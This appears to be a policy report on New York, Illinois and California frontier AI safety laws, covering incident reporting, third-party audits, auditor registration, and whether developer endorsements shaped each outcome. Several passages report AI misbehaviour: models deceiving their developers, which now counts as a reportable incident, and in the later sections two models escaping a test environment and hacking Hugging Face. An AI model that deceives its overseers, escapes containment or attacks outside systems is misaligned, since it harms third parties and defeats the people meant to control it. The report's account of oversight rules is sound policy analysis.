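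### The three versions compared

The amending bill passed the Senate on January 28, 2026 and the Assembly on March 11, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Hochul signed it on March 27, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The June text was supposed to take effect 90 days after she signed it. Counting calendar days, that was March 19, so the June text seems to have been in force for eight days before she signed the amending bill.

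The last column of the table is based on the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The column for Hochul's draft is based on news reports, and a dash marks points they don't cover.

| Provision | Bill of June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 9 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million training frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the draft |
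| Distilled models | Covered if they cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Developer may not deploy them | No ban | No ban |
| Safety document | Reasonable protections, with tests described in detail | The developer's general approach | How the developer handles each subject, in detail |
| Reportable incidents | Clear evidence of increased risk is enough | Generally only after harm | Death, injury or other catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows increased risk |
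| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days, sooner if death is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight office | None | — | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Independent audit | None | None | None |

### What New York has that California doesn't

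The best-known addition is the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't delay its report by keeping an investigation open. The sponsors took this wording from the June bill. Outside organizations can't claim to have invented the deadline, since 72 hours is a common standard for reporting cybersecurity breaches, as thezvi notes.

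The sponsors won back the June bill's deadline but not its definition of an incident. Under the June bill, a developer that discovered the theft of its most dangerous model would have had three days to tell the state. Under the amended law, as in California, the developer must report the theft only once someone is hurt or killed. The faster deadline matters most when a model deceives its developer outside a test, the one kind of incident that must be reported even if no one is hurt.

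New York requires a company's safety framework to describe "in detail" how it "handles" risks, where California's law says "approaches". The difference could matter in court, because a company could satisfy a duty to describe its approach with general principles, but to describe how it handles a risk, it should have to say what it actually does. Specific promises also make it easier to prove that a company broke its own framework, which both states can punish.

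The sponsors gained the oversight office in the final deal, as it was not in the June bill. In their letter, the parents had even praised the bill for not creating a new bureaucracy. Large developers must file a statement with the office every two years, naming their owners and a contact person, and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement is the closest the law comes to a license, although the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

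The office can also make rules to carry out the law, and can consider requiring companies to report or publish more than the law itself requires. In California, only the legislature can add such requirements. This power may matter more than the other additions because it lets the office respond to new risks without waiting for another bill. But the office can hardly use it to restore the ban on release, since the law mentions only more reporting and publication.

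New York did not take everything from California. The amended act has no whistleblower section and no plan for a public computing cluster.

### Gutted or a win

Dayen wrote that Hochul was "gutting" the bill in favor of language that large technology companies preferred. He was describing her draft, ten days before the final deal, but judging by the table, his description also fits most provisions of the amended law. The amended law drops the ban on release, the spending criterion, the rule on distilled models and most early incident reports. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90% and removes the attorney general's express power to seek a court order.

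Losing the rule on distilled models mattered less than it sounds, because under the June bill a developer had duties for a distilled model only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A source complained to Lapowsky that dropping the rule "let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly uses distillation. But DeepSeek could have trained several distilled models cheaply before the June bill applied to it.

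The sponsors called the law a victory. Gounardes told City & State that it was the strongest in the country, and Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling". Compared with California's law, both claims were fair at the time, except that New York's law lacked protection for whistleblowers. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. Even the American Innovators Network, in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, thanked Hochul for her amendments, though it still worried about a patchwork of state laws.

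Each reading depends on what the law is compared with. The sponsors did better than the realistic alternative in December, which was probably no New York law. But SB 53 was about to apply to the same large companies, so the parts that Hochul copied from it added little beyond a second state able to punish violations. New York's main gain is therefore the few clauses that go further than SB 53, especially those on the office and its power to make rules. "Gutted" fairly describes what happened to the June bill. Whether the law is also a win will depend largely on how the office uses that power.

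New York complicates Revanur's argument that each state law makes the next one easier to pass. California's law probably made it easier for Hochul to sign a bill, but it also gave her a finished, weaker text to offer in place of the one her legislature had passed.

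## Illinois and California in 2026: the turn to independent audits

Outside organizations have been asking for third-party audits since at least 2024. In 2025, legislators in California and New York dropped mandatory audits from their frontier AI bills before passing them. In 2026, Illinois enacted an audit requirement with almost no dissent, and California passed two laws about auditors.

### How the audit reached the Illinois legislature

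An Illinois House bill, *HB3506* (2025), would have required developers to publish a "safety and security protocol" and hire an outside auditor every year to assess whether they had followed it. California's SB 1047 had used the same term, so whoever wrote the Illinois bill had probably read SB 1047. HB3506 stalled in April 2025.

Illinois legislators tried again in February 2026 with SB 3261, which combined a frontier safety bill with rules to protect children from chatbots. Its provisions include third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to the official summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261*. Representative Daniel Didech introduced a House bill with the same title. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, supported the Senate bill from its first version, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

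OpenAI first supported a different bill, SB 3444. According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, it would have shielded frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The shield applied only if the developer had a public safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI". In April, Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261, which at the time included both the audits and liability for harm to children.

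On May 11 Senator Mary Edly-Allen moved the frontier rules into SB 315, an unrelated bill that had been idle for a year, by replacing its whole text. Her amendment kept the audits and left out the rules on children.

OpenAI reversed its position that same week. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who works on global affairs at the company, told the Senate in written testimony that OpenAI did not support the liability shield in SB 3444. She said the company had testified in favor of that bill for other reasons and had said nothing about the shield. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315. According to Transformer, this appears to be the first time OpenAI has backed third-party audits in a state bill.

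Both companies therefore endorsed a bill that already required annual audits, before either chamber had voted on it. Nothing public suggests that either company proposed the requirement. The Secure AI Project has a better claim to credit for it, since it backed the bill throughout, but the Illinois bill of 2025 and the California bills show that the idea was already circulating widely.

### Ten days of amendments

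The audit clause that the companies endorsed was loosely written. It required developers to hire "a third party" and required that party to follow best practices. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor.

Edly-Allen filed three more amendments between May 19 and 21. According to Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, they responded to requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The table compares the May 11 text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), with the version the Senate passed.

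| Provision | Text of May 11 | Text as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Who can audit | Any third party | One with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings |
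| Method | "Best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| What the auditor reports | Any instance of noncompliance the auditor identifies | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
| Confidential material | Auditor sees unredacted documents as needed | Auditor still sees them, but the developer can forbid copying or notes and insist on review at its offices |
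| What the state can read on request | The report, with redactions only where federal law requires them | The report, with redactions to protect trade secrets, security or public safety |

The new rules on competence and conflicts of interest answered Curran's complaint and made the audits more credible. Several other changes helped the developers. They gained a year and can now withhold parts of the auditor's report from the attorney general, who must enforce the law. The four parties' requests aren't public, so we can't tell who asked for which change.

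Another late addition protects the audit requirement. Illinois will let a developer comply with its law by following an equivalent federal one, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. Congress could still override the Illinois law altogether.

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52–5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110–0 six days later, as recorded in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The House made no changes. All five senators who voted against the bill were Republicans, but Curran, also a Republican, co-sponsored it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6.

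*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) names Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, as one of the advocates who helped shape the bill. Together with Schweikert's account of the amendments, this is fairly good evidence that the group influenced the text, although it doesn't link the group to particular clauses.

### What the law requires

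Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, mostly combines the California and New York laws. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Its requirements for the contents of a safety framework closely follow California's SB 53. It also uses California's word "approaches" for what the framework must describe, instead of New York's stricter "handles".

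Illinois adopts New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents; the deadline is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The 72-hour reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. As in California and New York, the theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury.

The incident rules take effect on January 1, 2027. From the same day, large developers must file a yearly statement of who owns them and pay a share of the state's costs. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later, though the audit duty can instead start 90 days after a company first becomes large enough. The law requires one audit a year, so some of the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

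The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the act. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow its framework, report on new models, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit doesn't have to cover them. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

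The auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework and does not determine whether a model is safe. If the framework says that two outside biologists will test each new model for its ability to help make a weapon, the auditor would check whether two biologists did so, but wouldn't have to ask whether two were enough or whether their tests were any good. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the audits as examining "model risks and mitigations", which makes them sound more demanding than they are. Wisor told Dougherty that a company could do everything its framework promised and still release something risky. He called the law a huge step but wanted outside evaluators to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release.

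A company that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Three million dollars is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company covered by the audit rule. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A critical audit report doesn't lead to a fine by itself, but it would help the attorney general find violations.

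### Auditing without agreed standards

The main argument against SB 315 was that nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. Ninia Linero, representing the technology trade group TechNet, said in committee on May 20 that the state would force private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. By then, Edly-Allen had filed the first amendment meant to clarify who could be an auditor.

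NetChoice (2026), another trade group, made the argument at greater length in testimony to the House. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but no standards body, regulator or industry group has written any for frontier model safety. No one licenses the auditors either. According to NetChoice, developers therefore had to hire auditors who did not exist or risk fines of up to $3 million. It asked legislators to remove the audit requirement, or at least to commission a study first and wait until the standards existed.

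Some of this testimony does not match the bill. NetChoice objected to a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a rule about causing children severe emotional distress, but the text the Senate had passed five days earlier contains neither. SB 3261 did contain the language on children's distress, so NetChoice may have reused objections to that bill. The $3 million limit also applies only to repeated violations.

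The audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which excludes nearly all startups. The American Innovators Network still objected to the cost. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, said startups with few or no lawyers would have to spend scarce capital on compliance. He responded to the point about the threshold by saying that $500 million will not seem like much as the AI industry grows. He also complained that Illinois had departed from the plan for three states to follow the same framework. Illinois had done so, and advocates liked the bill for that reason.

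*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the best reply to the objection about standards. It points out that auditors and developers have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will give people a reason to develop methods and train auditors. It also stresses that the audit is modest. An auditor can check whether a company kept a written promise even though experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe. Accountants and security firms already check whether companies follow their own procedures.

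This answers most of NetChoice's argument, though Illinois's timetable may be tight. When California's legislators added audits to SB 53 in 2025, they scheduled them to start in 2030 because there were few qualified auditors. That would have left more than four years to prepare, while Illinois allows about a year and a half. Schweikert also quotes Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who worries that modest requirements like these could become the permanent norm instead of a first step.

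A more serious weakness is that the audit can only be as good as the framework. The NYU center gives the example of a company that writes "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find that the company had broken this promise. The audit could even encourage vagueness, because every specific commitment gives the auditor something to find fault with. New York's stricter wording may limit the problem, since most companies will probably write one framework for all three states. The center would also like the Illinois agency to publish guidance on what makes an audit adequate, and other states to set minimum standards for frameworks.

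### California's laws on auditors

California addressed the shortage of trustworthy auditors with two bills, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney and AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. Bauer-Kahan had chaired the Assembly privacy committee when it added audits to SB 53 the year before.

SB 813 sets criteria for the state to designate independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. Developers can choose whether to use them. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a register of auditors by January 1, 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit." Both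 laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

Of the two states, only Illinois requires frontier developers to have audits, and it doesn't license the auditors. California will register auditors. The two laws could work well together, because the same audit firms will probably seek work in both states. But the deadline for California's register is a year after the first Illinois audits are due to begin.

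In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed private verification in the paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Under their proposal, governments would decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better methods. The government would supervise only a few regulators, so it would not need enough experts to examine every model itself. The nonprofit Fathom later campaigned for independent verification organizations and sponsored SB 813.

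The biggest difference between the 2019 proposal and SB 813 is that Hadfield and Clark wanted oversight to be compulsory. Under SB 813's voluntary scheme, the companies that most need checking can stay out, unless customers or insurers start asking for the state's approval. Under both versions, companies could also choose the most lenient verifier, so much depends on how strictly the state supervises the verifiers.

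Newsom's office called the laws the first of their kind in the country. But Transformer had reported in May that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot program for the same type of organization, so advocates were already having some success elsewhere.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both California bills, arguing that the state was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still being developed. This is nearly the opposite of NetChoice's complaint that Illinois had required audits without creating a system for them. OpenAI announced its support for both bills in a blog post on the day Newsom signed them, too late to help them pass, although it may have supported them privately earlier.

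### The September order and the November recommendations

On September 18, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. He directed state agencies to implement SB 813 and AB 1405 faster. He also convened a group of experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws and to advise on how companies and the state could ensure that someone can shut down a dangerous model. The governor's office linked the work to recent incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments.

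The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report on November 18. It had consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, whom the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists:

- Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, who was acting director of the White House science office under President Biden
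- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute
- Jason Goldman, a board member of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, who held early product jobs at Google and Twitter and was the first White House chief digital officer

The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI developers instead of leaving them to the companies. Independent bodies would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and maintain a verified way to shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

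The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The governor's office says this could cause people to lose track of how the technology is developing and lose control of it. A cap would go much further than anything in the Illinois law, which leaves companies free to decide what they build.

These recommendations impose no legal duties on developers, and the legislature would have to pass a bill to give the state most of these powers. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign such a bill.

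The recommendations nevertheless show how far Newsom has moved since 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that included a shutdown requirement and a state board to set audit standards. His administration now recommends shutdown powers and state standards, both of which outside organizations had campaigned for. Their campaign may not be what persuaded him. The recent incidents may have mattered more, and the experts could have reached the same conclusions without SB 1047.

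Hadfield's influence is easier to trace, because she helped originate private verification and then advised the state on its next steps. Mandatory independent oversight would bring California closer to what she and Clark proposed in 2019 than SB 813 does. It would also make the trade groups' objection about standards much harder to answer. An Illinois auditor can compare a company's conduct with the company's own promises, but a California verifier would have to test models against safety standards the state has yet to write.

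## Whether the wins depended on frontier developers' support

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois audit law before either chamber had voted on it. At least one frontier developer also praised the final California and New York laws. No developer formally endorsed SB 1047, the one frontier AI bill that a governor vetoed. If governors sign these bills only when a developer agrees, outside organizations have much less power than their list of laws suggests. But a company may also endorse a bill because it expects the bill to become law. The timing of each company's statement therefore matters, as does what the bill contained by then.

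### Developers' positions on four bills

The table covers the four frontier AI bills that reached a governor.

| Bill | Before the legislature's final votes | When the governor decided | How far the text had weakened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs (both August 21, 2024). Google and Meta had sent letters of concern | No announced changes | Partly. It lost a new state regulator, but kept audits, liability and the ban on unreasonably risky releases | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
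| SB 53, California | OpenAI asked for other frameworks to count as compliance (August 11, 2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill (September 8). Google took no public position | Anthropic in favor. Meta mildly positive | Heavily. It lost the audits, most early incident reports and 90% of the top penalty | Signed September 29, 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | No developer endorsed it. The AI Alliance, which includes Meta, opposed it (June 10, 2025). Anthropic had no official position | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the amended version (December 2025) | Almost entirely. SB 53's text replaced most of it | Signed December 19, 2025 |
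| SB 315, Illinois | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (May 2026) | No announced changes. Anthropic sent people to the signing | Slightly. It kept the audits but delayed them by a year | Signed July 6, 2026 |

OpenAI and Anthropic took very different positions on SB 1047 in letters dated August 21, 2024. OpenAI (2024) told Senator Wiener that frontier models raise questions of national security and competitiveness that only the federal government should handle. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company had suggested, and that it was "not certain" the benefits outweighed the costs. According to ThePrint, Meta warned that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development.

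A year later, OpenAI was less direct. Its letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked him to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not mention SB 53, but OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The signed law gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted, since the state can accept a federal standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict.

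A developer's silence is also hard to interpret. Google took no public position on SB 53, though trade groups it belongs to opposed the bill. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company favors rules that balance guardrails with innovation, and that SB 53 was "a step in that direction" (*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*).

Two entries could be classified differently. If Musk's remark that California should probably pass SB 1047 counts as a developer's endorsement, Newsom vetoed an endorsed bill and the pattern no longer holds. In New York, the companies publicly supported the law only when the final deal was reached. If support that late doesn't count as an endorsement, Hochul signed a law that no developer had endorsed.

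### Three explanations and the dates

The timing of Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is fairly consistent with it having helped persuade Governor Newsom. Anthropic (2025) announced its support three weeks before he signed the bill, when he may still have been undecided, and he had vetoed Wiener's previous bill. However, Newsom had called for safety protocols in his veto message and appointed the experts whose advice SB 53 followed. Before he signed, the former White House adviser Dean Ball already thought there was a strong chance he would.

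New York does not fit this explanation well. Hochul demanded California's text on December 9, when no developer had publicly backed the RAISE Act. Senator Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and that the sponsors "could not get them to see our point of view". Companies may have pressed her in private, since Axios reports that tech and AI lobbyists negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's SB 53. But that would be influence over the bill's text, and this explanation is about the decision to sign. In Illinois, both chambers passed SB 315 by margins large enough to override a veto, so Governor Pritzker's decision whether to sign mattered little.

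If developers instead back bills that are already going to pass, their support should come late. OpenAI's record seems to fit this pattern. It opposed SB 1047, lobbied against SB 53 and welcomed New York's law after the deal was reached. Andrews reports that Lehane then called the California and New York laws together "a big step in the right direction". By April 2026, according to Dougherty, another OpenAI representative was telling Illinois senators that the three states could set a national direction. OpenAI already had to obey SB 53, so a similar law in Illinois would burden it much less than SB 53 had. But the Illinois audit requirement was new, and OpenAI accepted it before anyone had voted.

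Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 late, four days before the Assembly's final vote, but it had been involved before then. Lobbying records show that it spent $200,000 to influence the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and Wiener's communications director told the outlet that the company gave technical assistance. If Anthropic had only wanted to be on the winning side, it could have waited and saved the money.

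The third explanation is that weakening the text won over the companies and the governor separately. If so, the amendments should come before the support, and a partly weakened bill should get only lukewarm support. The sequence of events in California closely fits this explanation. SB 1047 lost some of its provisions, Anthropic moved from asking for amendments to cautious approval, and Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 lost far more, Anthropic endorsed it three days after the last amendments, and Newsom signed it. In New York, Tech:NYC had lobbied against the RAISE Act but praised the version that followed California's law.

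Anthropic's 2024 letter lists its remaining concerns about SB 1047, including the rules on audits, customer checks by cloud providers, short deadlines for incident reports and broad whistleblower protections. SB 53, as signed, requires no audits or customer checks, gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, and limits whistleblower protections to some employees. These differences help explain why Anthropic could support SB 53 without reservations, but they don't show that Anthropic brought them about, because trade groups had objected to several of the same provisions.

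SB 53 also left out things Anthropic had wanted to keep. In 2024 the company listed clearer liability for disasters among SB 1047's main benefits. It warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. SB 53 has no comparable liability clause, but Anthropic still endorsed it. The company would probably have accepted a stronger bill, which suggests that the governor or the trade groups were harder to satisfy than Anthropic. Its views may also have shifted. Anthropic had earlier called SB 1047 a feasible burden, but its 2025 letter of support, reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), complained that prescriptive technical mandates had "plagued" that bill.

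Illinois is the hardest case for the third explanation, weakening, because both companies endorsed SB 315 before most of the amendments that made the audits easier on them. Still, the version that passed was milder than SB 1047 in one important respect, because it did not ban the release of risky models. Overall, weakening fits the dates best. Persuasion may have mattered in California in 2025, and OpenAI probably found state laws easier to support once it had to follow one.

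A single event can also prompt both companies and governors to act. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing and to improve their cybersecurity. Four weeks later, Newsom issued his September order, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026) describes as reviving parts of SB 1047. The incident was reason enough for both to act, so the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI persuaded Newsom.

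### Legislatures that went ahead without developers

Developers' support seems to have mattered less to legislatures than to governors. California's legislature passed SB 1047 over opposition from OpenAI and objections from Google and Meta. New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act 58–1 without any developer's endorsement. Of the 79 letters New York legislators had received about the bill, 73 supported it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Just after the vote, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no official position on the bill, but he called some key definitions too broad or unclear and saw a risk to smaller companies, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

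No California senator voted against the narrow spring version of SB 53, but eight voted against the much broader version that Anthropic had endorsed. The bill's content seems to have mattered more to those eight than Anthropic's endorsement.

These votes may exaggerate how willing legislators are to defy the industry. A legislator who expects the governor to veto or soften a popular bill can vote for it at little risk. New York's chapter amendments make this especially easy. The legislators who voted for the June text may have sincerely supported it, but they never had to defend it against companies once it was in force.

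A developer's support doesn't guarantee success either. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed California bills and ballot measures, often with online safety groups, "with mixed results". In Illinois, the bill that OpenAI first supported lost out to SB 315.

### The 99–1 vote against a moratorium

The clearest defeat for most large developers came in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

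AI safety groups were one part of a broad coalition against the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected to it, as had 17 Republican governors. Child-safety groups and musicians opposed it because it threatened state laws that protected children and musicians. Encode mainly contributed by organizing open letters against it.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, did more than any other senator to end the moratorium. She first agreed with Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, to shorten it to five years and add exceptions. She then abandoned the compromise and proposed the amendment that removed the whole clause. She said she worried that technology companies would keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives, a concern that had little to do with the catastrophic risks that safety groups emphasize.

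Developers were divided over the proposed decade-long moratorium on state AI regulation. In a June 5 New York Times essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urged Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead of freezing state regulation (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency, argues against Trump bill’s decade-long state*). That same month, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, a position close to the moratorium's purpose but not an endorsement of the moratorium itself.

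The vote shows that a coalition including safety groups could defeat a moratorium that several of the largest AI companies wanted. Such a coalition still might not be able to pass a new law against those companies' wishes, since blocking a clause in a larger bill is usually easier. The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it once the compromise had failed, and other supporters probably did the same because they had already lost.

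The safety groups were probably not decisive on their own. Governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their states' powers, and Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's laws. They would likely have objected even if no one had worried about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's opposition may have helped persuade some senators, but the state officials' opposition did not depend on a developer's support.

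### What a split among developers is worth

A developer's opinion on whether a bill is workable is persuasive because the developer would bear the burden of complying with it. An outside organization can argue that a rule is reasonable, but it has no models of its own to apply the rule to.

An endorsement also makes it harder for other companies to claim that a duty is impossible to meet. Anthropic and Senator Wiener's office both argued for SB 53 by noting that large developers already followed or had promised similar practices. New York's sponsors made the same case without an endorsement by pointing to the companies that had signed the EU code. A company's existing practices can therefore be almost as useful to advocates as its position on a bill.

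SB 1047 failed even though frontier developers were split over it. Anthropic was cautiously positive and Musk was in favor, but 165 companies and organizations registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. SB 53 had nine registered opponents in September 2025. The much smaller opposition probably made SB 53 safer for Newsom to sign, and Anthropic's endorsement accounts for only a small part of the drop in opposition.

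Legislators also have to ask why a company wants a rule. When OpenAI proposed stricter duties in August 2026, Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, but that the protections might still be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had made the same point about costs to argue for lighter rules, telling Newsom that large companies could absorb compliance costs and young ones often could not. A company's endorsement is therefore better evidence that it can afford a rule than that the rule is good.

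### What Anthropic's support implies

SB 53 is the best argument for having a safety-minded company at the frontier. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the law's main duties covered only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic was the only one of the five to endorse the bill before the final votes. OpenAI wanted a way around state rules, and Google was silent. If Newsom needed a frontier developer's approval before signing, it is hard to see who else would have given it at the time. A company that built no frontier models could have praised the bill, but other companies would have borne the costs of complying.

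The last step of this argument is the weakest, because nobody has shown that Newsom needed the endorsement. He had promised safety rules, the opposition had shrunk, and the text was weaker than Anthropic required. The company's support may have made him more likely to sign even if it wasn't necessary.

In Illinois, OpenAI endorsed the strictest audit requirement in the country after fighting two California bills. This suggests that a developer can provide the same kind of support even if it wasn't founded to make AI safe. If Revanur is right that outside pressure helped change OpenAI's position, outside organizations can sometimes win a developer's support without building a company of their own. But OpenAI's endorsement didn't come until 2026. Anthropic was willing to back a binding state law earlier, which matters if the dangers are only a few years away.

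Anthropic's influence also worked against some of the outsiders' proposals. In 2024 it won changes to SB 1047, including the removal of the planned state regulator. In June 2025 Clark's criticism of the RAISE Act became public while trade groups were asking Hochul for a veto. Gounardes told TechCrunch that the criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies (*New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*). Doubts from a company known for caring about safety probably damage a safety bill more than doubts from one that opposes most regulation.

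The argument also does little to settle whether anyone should found another such company. Once one frontier developer has said it can comply with a bill, a second endorsement adds less. The first endorsement mattered most in September 2025, when the other companies were still opposed or silent. Since then, OpenAI has backed the Illinois law and two California laws on auditors, and Xinhua reports that OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

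### How much four bills can show

The pattern in the table could easily have arisen by chance, even if endorsements had no effect. If exactly one of the four bills was going to be vetoed, and each was equally likely to be, there was a one in four chance that it would be SB 1047, the only bill without a developer's formal approval by the end. If New York's late statements of support don't count, two bills lacked an endorsement, and the chance that the vetoed bill would be one of them was one in two.

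The four bills also resemble stages of one long negotiation more than separate experiments. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 shaped SB 53, Hochul copied SB 53, and Illinois combined the California and New York laws. Many of the same companies and advocates took part each time and learned from the previous round.

Much of that negotiation was also private. A company's public position may differ from what it told the governor, and an endorsement may be part of an undisclosed bargain.

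No bill has yet passed a legislature and gone to a governor over the public opposition of every frontier developer. Such a case would best show whether the wins depended on developers' support. SB 1047 had Musk's support and Anthropic's cautious approval, and most developers said nothing publicly about the RAISE Act before it passed.

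## How independent the outside organizations were

A developer can influence a bill without endorsing it, for example by funding the groups that draft it, hiring their staff, or helping elect legislators it likes. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) quotes letters from 2024 in which Senator Ted Cruz claimed that large AI companies were influencing the Biden administration "from the inside" in roughly this way. If he was right, some of the wins credited to outside organizations should be credited to developers.

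The payments, jobs and dates behind this charge are mostly well documented. That developers dictated anyone's positions is an inference from them.

### Open Philanthropy's money

Most of the suspicion concerns one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports these grants:

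| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| CSET | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
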